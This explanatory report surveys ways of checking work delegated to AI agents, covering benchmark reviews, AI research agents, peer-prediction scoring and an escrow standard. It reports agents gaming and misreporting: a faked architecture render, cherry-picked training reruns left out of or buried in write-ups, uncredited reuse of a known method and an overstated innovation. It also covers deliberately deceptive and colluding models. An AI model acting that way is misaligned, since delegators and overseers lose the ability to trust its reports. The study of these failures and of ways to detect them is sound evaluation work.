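|---|---|---|
| Work | A fully specified office task | A whole freelance project |
| Average human time | 6.7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Question for the grader | Which deliverable is better? | Is it as good as the professional's, and would a reasonable client accept it? |
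| Human work identified | No | Yes, as the reference |
| Average review | 109 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The type of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which models handle well. Many projects in the index involve 3D models, video or architectural drawings, where an agent has to use specialised software and inspect its output closely. Length alone is a weaker explanation, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as projects took people longer.

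A whole project also gives an agent more chances to fail. If a project had ten independent parts and the agent did each one acceptably 85% of the time, all ten would be acceptable only about 20% of the time. Knowing which deliverable is the professional's could also make evaluators stricter, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 80 points.

Neither figure measures the share of a job that a model could take over. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even the freelance projects are too self-contained for a high score to imply that a profession could be automated. Their organisation, Epoch AI, later tested models on its own work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and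 GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% of the rubric points, which does not mean that 65% of the work was ready to use.

### Whether checking becomes the scarce part

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini and colleagues argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge are making tasks cheaper to automate. They argue that verification, meanwhile, is becoming more expensive because expertise is scarce and the consequences of a decision can take a long time to appear. For some tasks, checking can become too expensive to be worthwhile even though it is technically possible. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use the results unchecked and let hidden risks build up rather than slow down.

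The GDPval figures support part of this argument, since they show review taking a larger share of the cost as models improve. With GPT-5, review made up 28% of the $307 cost per task. If 84.9% of attempts were acceptable and the other costs stayed the same, the total would fall to $141 and review would make up 61% of it. Even a perfect, free model would be only 4.2 times cheaper than a professional if expert review still cost $86 per result. OpenAI measured review time only once, so GDPval provides no evidence on whether review is becoming more expensive.

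The formula also shows when skipping the review is cheapest. The table compares three choices, again assuming an 18% error rate for the expert and counting GPT-5.5's wins and ties as good results. Each cell gives the range of losses per bad result over which that choice is cheapest.

| Situation | Use unchecked | Review, then redo rejected work | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% of results good | Under $580 | $580–$620 | Over $620 |
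| 84.9% good | Under $1,500 | $1,500–$6,400 | Over $6,400 |
| 84.9% good, review costs half as much | Under $1,150 | $1,150–$8,000 | Over $8,000 |

A better model makes it rational to leave more work unchecked, as Catalini and colleagues predict. Delegating a task and checking the result is almost never the cheapest choice at 39%, but a better model also makes this worthwhile for tasks with much higher stakes. The calculation assumes that the delegator knows about the loss and bears it. If the loss falls on customers or stays hidden for years, the delegator will leave too much unchecked.

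Halving the cost of review would widen the middle range in both directions, so it matters whether AI can reduce the cost that much without more mistakes. The selective judges in the previous section reduced costs by sending only uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a person. AI checks can also improve work before an expert sees it. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its files and had another copy pick the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. At $361 per task, that saves about $18, as much as cutting the expert's review time by a fifth.

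The evidence is less favorable to letting a model make the final decision on difficult work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its overall acceptance rate on earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which the Center considers one of current agents' weakest skills.

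The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could help a delegator choose a model. Scale AI continues to use human evaluators for the published scores, but says human evaluation is too slow and expensive to test new agents often.

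## AI research results returned without an answer key

GDPval's graders could compare each model's work with a professional's, but someone who delegates a research question usually has nothing to compare the result with. A complete paper, with tables and references, can still report findings that are wrong, already known or useless. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

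### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent and asked the original authors to review the paper it returned, a method they call shadow evaluation. Because the original papers were not public, the agents could not look up the findings or remember them from training. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

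One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its parameters. The agent had to supply a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and at least one test of a behaviour it had not trained directly. The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make the model's predictions materially worse, but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use a feature of TabPFN that other kinds of model lack.

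Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had internet access, rented GPUs and $3,000 for model calls. The researchers gave them five days, then extended the deadline to six. The agents could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the paper and the conference's review form. The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable final version.

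The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers, but the original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
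| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

### Why the authors rejected the papers

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, but their failure doesn't rule out others. The agent also proposed an alarm that didn't use the model's internals. The paper described this alarm in two incompatible ways, and Nguyen recognised one version as a published method and the other as part of a different published method.

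David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the paper on personality traits. He found that the agent had picked its five main traits without a principled reason. It had trained models on text typical of a trait and measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. According to the paper itself, changing parameters worked no better than the main existing technique, adjusting a model's internal activity, once both had the same capacity.

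The agent had nominally delivered all three items the question asked for. Its test of untrained behaviour checked whether models trained on a harmless tone would start taking harmful actions, and they didn't. The agent's reviewing subagent called this result "close to definitional". A rubric that listed the three items could have passed the paper.

The work had some value. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa also considered one result significant, that a model can adopt the style of a misaligned model without giving very misaligned answers. A delegator looking for leads might have accepted some of this work.

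In fifteen rounds of review, the subagent never recommended accepting the agents' papers, and it raised many of the objections the authors later made. But it listed the most damaging ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agent studying personality traits had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

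### What two cases can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent would produce an acceptable paper. If that were the true rate, both attempts would fail 49% of the time. At 95% confidence, two failures are compatible with any success rate up to 78%.

The study provides better evidence about how agents fail. Neither run's score was close to acceptance, and Kirgis and colleagues found the same faults in both runs' logs. Most of these faults recurred when they gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent program. This agent did find real data to test on, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving little for scaling up its solution or writing the paper.

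The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases could have affected the scores, but other experts can check many of the reviewers' specific objections, such as the overlap with published methods. The study did not include Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

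Blind peer review would remove some of the bias, but acceptance would depend heavily on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that were accepted. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

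### Matching a human method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that uses a score instead of a reviewer's opinion. Agents had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. The test compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, and had no internet access.

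The main measure is the share of the human improvement that the agent achieved:

(A − B) / (S − B),

where A is the score with the agent's technique, B the score with the existing method and S the score with SDPO. If B were 60 and S were 70, an agent that reached 61.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its technique made training much slower. Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the parts of the method within the task's scope, which reduced the figure to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from existing methods Sol had access to.

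In its write-up, Fable 5 claimed that its technique improved performance, but Owen and Bye found that it did not. The apparent gain came from repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest results. Fable 5 described these reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in the write-up. Sol also did such reruns and left them out of its write-up altogether.

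Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless technique look valuable. Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, and the human method gains five points. The best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, so a technique that does nothing appears to achieve 31% of the human gain.

Sol behaved differently in the two studies. In the shadow evaluation, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the Opus agents either. The difference may be because Epoch AI's task had a number to beat, which gave the agents a reason to inflate their results. But the shadow evaluation had only one such Sol run, and the two studies used different tasks and agent set-ups.

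### Models that already knew the method

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, before Epoch AI finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorised its details. The test therefore measured only whether they could make the method work, not whether they could discover it.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO or any other earlier work, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, although that change had contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but none of the three models matched the paper's result, so having the idea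 was not the only difficulty.

A delegator who looked only at the scores would have ranked GPT-6 Astra first for innovation, even though it had mostly reproduced someone else's work from memory. That might not matter to a company that just wants a better model, but it would matter a great deal to one that had commissioned original research or planned to patent the result.

### Better results on fixed targets

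Agents have done much better when they can measure their own progress towards a fixed target. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The baseline is 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600, so an agent that needed 2,807 would close 70% of the gap. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 performed much better than the other models. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

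*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a record in a similar contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly saved time by shortening the training schedule, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable started from a stronger existing program and added new ideas to it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye likewise describe progress as exceptionally fast and say recent models score far better on their test than models would have a year earlier.

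These successes are compatible with the rejected papers. In a speedrun, an agent gets a score after every trial and can discard whatever doesn't help. None of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method, but an old idea that works is good enough for a delegator who wants faster training. In the shadow evaluations, much of the task was deciding what to measure and when to start again. Newer models may be better at these decisions too, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on the organisation's own work tasks, which are broader than AI research.

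### Which errors each check catches

Few delegators have an unpublished human result to use as a target. They can get some of the same protection by recording the baseline score, the smallest worthwhile gain and the permitted computing time before the work starts, and by withholding the final test data from the worker. A score obtained this way shows whether a technique improves on the baseline and by how much, but not whether the technique is new, whether the explanation for it is right or whether the question was worth asking.

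**Rerunning the code** catches invented numbers, missing files and results that depend on an unrecorded step. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, subagents misreported results five times, and the directing agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. A rerun does not catch code that runs correctly but calculates the wrong thing. Kirgis and colleagues rejected the agents' papers even though the agents had supplied scripts that reproduced every result.

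A stricter form of replication is to have someone rewrite the program from the paper's description alone, which can also reveal programming errors and steps that the worker left out. The TabPFN paper gave two descriptions of the alarm, so anyone who tried this would have had to ask which was correct. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have become far better at reproducing published research, so a delegator could give this job to a second agent.

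Testing on **fresh data** reveals techniques that work only on the examples the worker used to develop them. The TabPFN agent had tested its alarm mostly on artificial changes to the data, where it scored 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On real changes it scored 0.60, losing more than 60% of its advantage over guessing. Bespoke Labs, which tests agents on similar tasks, also finds gains that disappear on hidden test data. It runs the work and the verifier in separate containers, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the grading.

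**Fair baselines** reveal gains that come from extra resources or a weak comparison method. Sol's drop from 35% to 15% came partly from comparing training runs of similar length. The agent studying personality traits overturned its own headline claim when it gave a rival technique the same training budget. The TabPFN agent had compared its alarm with its own version of a published method, although the original code was available. If that version was worse than the original, the alarm would have looked better than it was.

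**Repeating training runs with different random seeds**, the numbers that fix each run's random choices, helps show whether a gain was luck. The delegator should choose new seeds and report every run, since a worker that picks the seeds can also pick the best results. If scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, five runs of the new technique and five of the baseline give a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference. That is enough to confirm a five-point gain but not a half-point one. If one run took 50 GPU-hours, the ten runs would take 500, a sixth of what each agent in Epoch AI's test received. The image-classifier contest ran each solution 200 times, which would reduce the standard error to 0.1 points but is practical only when training is very short.

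**Matching each claim to its evidence** catches conclusions that go beyond what the experiments show. The delegator lists the claims in the summary and looks for the result that supports each one. For the claim that nothing inside TabPFN could improve the alarm, the delegator would have found only a few failed attempts. If a worker credits its gain to a particular component, the delegator can remove that component and rerun the training. This would have shown that the change Fable 5.1 presented as its main innovation was not the source of its gain.

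Uncredited earlier work is harder to detect because the evidence is outside the write-up. Epoch AI found it in the agents' logs, and Nguyen found it because he knew the field.

### When to bring in the expert

Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because thorough grading takes an expert days. It therefore makes sense to run quicker checks first and have an expert grade only the papers that pass. Some of these checks are trivial, such as counting pages. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which alone would have led the conference to reject them without review.

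AI reviewers could do more of the screening, but nobody knows how many good papers they would reject. The subagent rejected every draft of two bad papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. The study therefore provides some evidence that b, the chance of passing a bad result, is low for this reviewer, but it provides none about a, the chance of passing a good one. Reviewers also differ in strictness. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. A delegator could estimate both rates by testing the AI reviewer on a mix of papers that experts had already accepted and rejected, preferably ones too recent to be in its training data.

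## Scoring work by what it shares with independent answers

The experts in the previous section needed days to grade each research paper, and many delegators have no such expert. Peer prediction needs neither an expert nor a known answer. The delegator gives the same material to two workers that cannot communicate, and scores one worker's answer by how much it helps to predict the other's. If a worker reads a contract carefully and reports that the supplier can cancel without notice, another careful reader will probably report the same thing. An answer like "The contract has strengths and weaknesses" doesn't help to predict the other worker's answer, because it fits every contract. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method in 2005 to reward people for subjective reports that nobody can verify.

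### Why agreement alone is a bad score

Suppose two careful workers read the same 1,000 contracts, half of which contain an unfair clause. Each is right about 90% of them, and their mistakes are independent, so they agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Two lazy workers who read nothing and each mark a random 95% of the contracts "no unfair clause" agree on 90.5%. A delegator who paid for agreement would pay the lazy pair more.

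Mutual information compares how often two answers occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))].

The sum runs over every combination of answers, and the unit is the bit. The careful workers both report a clause on 41% of contracts, both report none on 41%, and disagree in each direction on 9%. If their answers were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have a share of 25%. Their mutual information is therefore

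0.82 × log₂(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × log₂(0.09/0.25) ≈ 0.32 bits.

For the lazy workers, every combination occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, so each logarithm is zero and so is the total.

A single answer x gets the score log₂ [P(y | x) / P(y)], where y is the other worker's answer. When one careful worker reports a clause, the chance that the other also reports it rises from 50% to 82%. The first worker scores 0.71 bits if the other agrees and −1.47 if not, for an average of 0.32. A careful worker still gets a negative score on 18% of contracts, and on half of those the other worker made the mistake.

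### Estimating shared information with a language model

Written reports almost never repeat the same wording, so nobody can count how often two of them occur together. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, take the probabilities from a language model instead. Their score, GEM, compares a candidate review of a scientific paper with a reference review of the same paper, which must be written independently by someone else but need not be ideal. A small Llama model assigns a probability to each token of the reference, first with the candidate review in its prompt and then without it. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities of the whole reference.

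Two reviews can also resemble each other in style or topic. To remove much of this similarity, GPT-4o first rewrites each review as a list of short judgements that begin with phrases such as "The reviewer criticizes". A variant, GEM-S, also shows the Llama model the paper's abstract in both cases, so that a candidate gets little credit for points anyone could guess from the abstract. Suppose the reference review includes a complaint about a missing comparison, and the candidate review raises the probability of that complaint from 2% to 10%, which is worth 2.3 bits. If the abstract alone would have raised it to 8%, the candidate adds only 0.3 bits.

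In theory, a worker cannot raise its score by deleting or garbling what it found, because neither can increase the true mutual information between its answer and an independent reference. In practice, the score is an estimate based on a language model's probabilities. It has this property only to the extent that those probabilities are accurate, so it needs testing.

### Degraded and padded reviews

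Xu and colleagues took 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with three human reviews of each. One review served as the candidate and the other two as references. They made the candidate worse, or changed it without adding anything, and measured the change in average score in standard deviations. For comparison, GPT-4o graded the same reviews directly, with access to the full paper.

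| Change to the review | GPT-4o as grader | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete, then fill the gaps with empty sentences | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Pad with meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

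GPT-4o was better at noticing missing sentences, but it preferred reviews by a model that had not read the paper. GEM and GEM-S scores moved in the right direction every time. GPT-4o's scores correlated somewhat better with an instructor's grades for students' reviews of each other's project proposals (0.54, against 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM).

These score differences are small for judging a single review. If the scores follow a bell curve, GEM-S would score a random genuine review above a random abstract-only one about 66% of the time, and GEM about 55%. The resistance to padding also depended on the model used for the rewriting step. When Xu and colleagues used a Llama model instead of GPT-4o, padding raised the scores by 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations.

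Changing what is subtracted can also change the ranking of workers. Several large language models beat the average human reviewer on both GEM and GEM-S. When the researchers also subtracted what the Llama model could predict using the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated, the human reviewers came first. The researchers suspect that models repeat these points, while people leave them out.

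### Asking whether two answers have the same source

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, so Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, instead ask a model whether two answers seem to come from the same source. They test real pairs, which share a source, and shuffled pairs, which don't. The score is the share of real pairs that the model labels as matching minus the share of shuffled pairs that it labels as matching. If those shares are 80% and 10%, the score is 0.7. Generic answers score about zero because they match everything equally well. The calculation has the same form as a − b, the earlier measure of how well a verifier separates good results from bad.

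Robertson and Koyejo gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 instructions in each of ten domains of translation, summarization and peer review. Some asked for faithful work, sometimes in an unusual style, and others asked for distortion or minimal effort. The same-source score clearly separated the two groups in all ten domains. When GPT-4o-mini instead picked the better answer without seeing the source, its choices clearly separated the groups in only four domains. With the source, they did so in nine, and in two of those the separation was clearer than with the same-source score.

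These comparisons average over many answers. For individual pairs, the score was higher for two faithful answers than for a faithful and a problematic one 70–77% of the time in nine domains, but only 54% in peer review. Inserting odd patterns or flipping the case of letters in summaries of Reddit posts lowered this rate modestly, from 77% to 71% at worst.

However, a false answer can still contain many details from its source. On news articles, summaries that added a conspiracy theory scored 0.62, almost as high as the human-written ones at 0.64. On scientific papers, AI reviews in the "Result Manipulation" category scored 0.89, higher than the human reviews at 0.82. These scores suggest that the same-source question measures how much an answer draws on the material more than whether it is true. The model judge did worse on the news articles, where it strongly preferred the conspiracy theories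 to the human summaries.

### A larger set of manipulations

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared these methods on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They also tried a new version of the same-source score that breaks the reference into separate statements. A model decides which of these the candidate supports, then does the same with statements from an unrelated reference. The score is the share supported from the candidate's own reference minus the share supported from the unrelated one. A candidate that supports six of ten statements from its own reference and one of ten from the unrelated one scores 0.5, while a generic candidate that supports three of ten from each scores 0.

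| Method | Degradations that did not lower the score (of 37) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Four model judges | 4–10 | 18–26 |
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| Same source, whole answers | 15 | 0 |
| Same source, separate statements | 3 | 0 |

A method passes the test in the last column if its average score does not rise significantly, so one that returned random numbers would pass nearly every time. Insensitivity of this kind partly explains the whole-answer version's perfect record. On two sets of reviews, its scores did not change reliably when the researchers reversed a review's verdict and kept its details. The evidence that the statement version is robust is much stronger, because it also detected 34 of the 37 degradations.

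All three it missed were answers a model had written from superficial information. The judges did worse on these, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored such medical answers 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. For question answering, though, the superficial information was the question itself, so some of the new answers may really have been better.

Direct grading still matched human ratings more closely when nobody had manipulated the work to raise its score. Across four datasets, the statement version's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, compared with 0.26 to 0.63 for GPT-5-mini as a judge. Xu and colleagues also used a fixed list of manipulations, and a worker trained to maximize the score might find others.

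### Small models that score larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* to test whether a model is answering honestly. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one worker's answer with and without seeing another worker's answer. They prove that if everyone has the same prior beliefs, answering honestly is each worker's best response when the others answer honestly.

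Their dataset has 37,079 questions from 85 domains. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then trained it again on pairs of answers that peer prediction had ranked. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ranking the answers with a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise improved models' accuracy on mathematics problems without labels.

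Qiu and colleagues found that weaker experts were often better at exposing deception. For example, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version of one Qwen model above the deceptive version on 79% of questions, while an expert with 3 billion did so on only 44%. They explain that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions. The pattern was uneven, and the researchers advise trying several experts on tasks with known answers.

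Detecting deception is also easier than detecting mistakes. The best expert's scores correlated only 0.19 with whether an answer was correct, and the largest expert's correlated −0.16. Such correlations are always low when answers are simply right or wrong, but a model judge reached 0.24 on the same test. Averaged by subject, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where workers with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

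### Workers that make the same mistakes

All of these methods assume that the two answers are related only through the material, but workers built on similar models also share training data and habits. In the contract example, two copies of one model might make exactly the same mistakes. Each would still be right 90% of the time, but they would always agree, and their mutual information would rise from 0.32 bits to 1 bit.

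Plenty of evidence shows that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges supplied only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the test items, while the expected number would have been less than one if their mistakes had been independent.

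An obvious reply is to use workers from different model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

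If two workers each have an error rate of 20%, they are both wrong 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 9.8% of the time when the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, but halving both error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. Pairing models from different families had a similarly small effect in measurements that read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. It lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, the rate rose slightly. A more accurate second worker is therefore usually a better choice than one chosen for being different.

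On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their ordinary outputs were false. Gorbett and colleagues can detect some of these without an answer key by presenting opposite claims separately, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. Using this method, they proved that at least 2–11% of the jointly accepted claims were false, but the method cannot detect a shared mistake when both models accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

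Qiu and colleagues reply to a related objection, that peer prediction merely rewards similarity to an honest majority. They repeated their tests with workers from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and weak experts still did well. But these tests concern workers that deceive, and honest workers who share a misconception might still reward each other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2024 paper. If every reference review came from GPT-4o, their method could unfairly rank GPT-4o first, so they want references that contain original human information.

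### Workers that coordinate

Two workers could also agree in advance to report an unfair clause whenever a contract has an even number of pages. If half of the contracts do, the workers always agree and score 1 bit, three times as much as the careful pair, although their reports are worthless. Subtracting what fits any contract does not help, because the page count is specific to each one. The proofs don't cover this trick because they assume that a worker can only report or distort what it learned from doing the task, which doesn't include the page count. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test workers that deliberately add useless details another answer is likely to share.

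Coordination does not have to be deliberate. Qiu and colleagues gave the same instruction to deceive to one, two or three workers out of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive worker scored below the honest ones, but deceptive workers scored above them once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest workers still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three workers were deceptive. The researchers have no general protection against collusion. A delegator can make collusion harder by keeping workers separate and mixing in references from a trusted source.

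### Correct answers that nobody else gives

A worker that notices something every other worker misses gets no credit for it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how often this could matter. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, so a correct answer lost the vote on about 14% of them.

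Mutual information favors rare findings more than a vote does, provided that other reviewers occasionally report them. Suppose a serious flaw is mentioned in 0.1% of reviews overall, but in 5% of the other reviews of a paper that has it. A reviewer who reports the flaw gains 5.6 bits if the reference review mentions it and loses 0.07 if not, for an average gain of about 0.2 bits. The reviewer still loses in 95% of individual comparisons, and a common complaint found in 20% of reviews overall but 60% of the other reviews of a paper it applies to would gain almost three times as much on average. Using several references makes the score depend less on luck, but common points keep their advantage.

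Another reply, from Qiu and colleagues, is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a correct answer with full reasoning may help to predict a mistaken one. This is plausible for mathematics but less so for a one-line verdict on a contract. Robertson and Koyejo advise using their score alongside expert judgement, because the score measures information shared with peers, not correctness.

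### The cost of a second answer

For office work like the GDPval tasks, a second AI answer costs less than a hundredth as much as an expert's review. For long research projects, a second answer could require paying for another full run. If a person has to write the reference answer, the method can cost more than the review it replaces, since doing a GDPval task by hand cost about four times as much as reviewing it. The method suits peer review partly because several people already write reviews of the same paper.

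The scoring itself takes slightly more compute than direct grading. Qiu and colleagues needed 20–80 GPU-hours to score two models on their full dataset, while a model judge needed 10–30 to grade one model. Comparing every answer with every other takes more compute as the number of workers grows. With 30 workers, Robertson and Koyejo made 870 comparisons for each item.

Scores this noisy are better for comparing workers than for deciding whether to accept a single result. Given the effect in the first table, a delegator using GEM-S would need about 50 reviews from each of two workers to have an 80% chance of detecting that one of them read only the abstracts. With plain GEM, the delegator would need about 430 from each. The delegator could duplicate one job in ten without telling the workers which, and get 50 scored reviews from 500 jobs. This would add about a tenth to the cost of the work.

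## Holding payment until an evaluator approves the work

An escrow holds the payment for delegated work until someone decides who should have it. Without one, a delegator that pays first risks getting bad work, and a worker that delivers first risks never being paid.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a standard escrow for Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs programs. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out only as their code allows. The escrow involves a delegator, a worker and an evaluator. The evaluator can be a person, an AI agent or another smart contract.

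### One job from funding to payment

Suppose a delegator offers $100 for a report on the electric-car market, due on Friday. It creates a job with a description, a deadline and a named evaluator. It can choose the worker later, but nobody can change the evaluator once the job exists. After agreeing on the price, the delegator moves $100 into the contract. The worker submits a short code that identifies its report and sends the report separately. If the evaluator approves the work, the contract pays the worker, minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects it, the delegator gets the full $100 back.

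| Stage | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Delegator | Pay the price into escrow, or cancel |
| Funded | Worker | Submit the work |
| Funded | Evaluator | Reject, which refunds the delegator |
| Submitted | Evaluator | Approve, which pays the worker, or reject, which refunds the delegator |
| Funded or submitted, after the deadline | Anyone | Trigger a refund to the delegator |

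Completion, rejection and expiry are all final, but the deadline does not close the job automatically. Until someone triggers the refund, the evaluator can still approve the report, so after Friday the outcome depends on who acts first.

### Why only the evaluator can release the payment

After submission, the delegator and the worker both have a reason to cheat. If the delegator could withdraw the money, it might read the report and take its $100 back, and if the worker could release the money, it might submit an empty file. Crapis and colleagues therefore let only the evaluator decide whether the worker gets paid.

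A delegator can name itself as the evaluator, which avoids the cost of a third party but lets the delegator reject the report and still use it. In the proposal's discussion thread on Ethereum Magicians, a developers' forum, one participant asked why the delegator cannot release the money itself, since most jobs end without a dispute. Letting the delegator approve but not reject would be safe for the worker and save a separate evaluator's time, but ERC-8183 has no such rule. Another participant objected that rejection is final even if a minor revision would have fixed the work.

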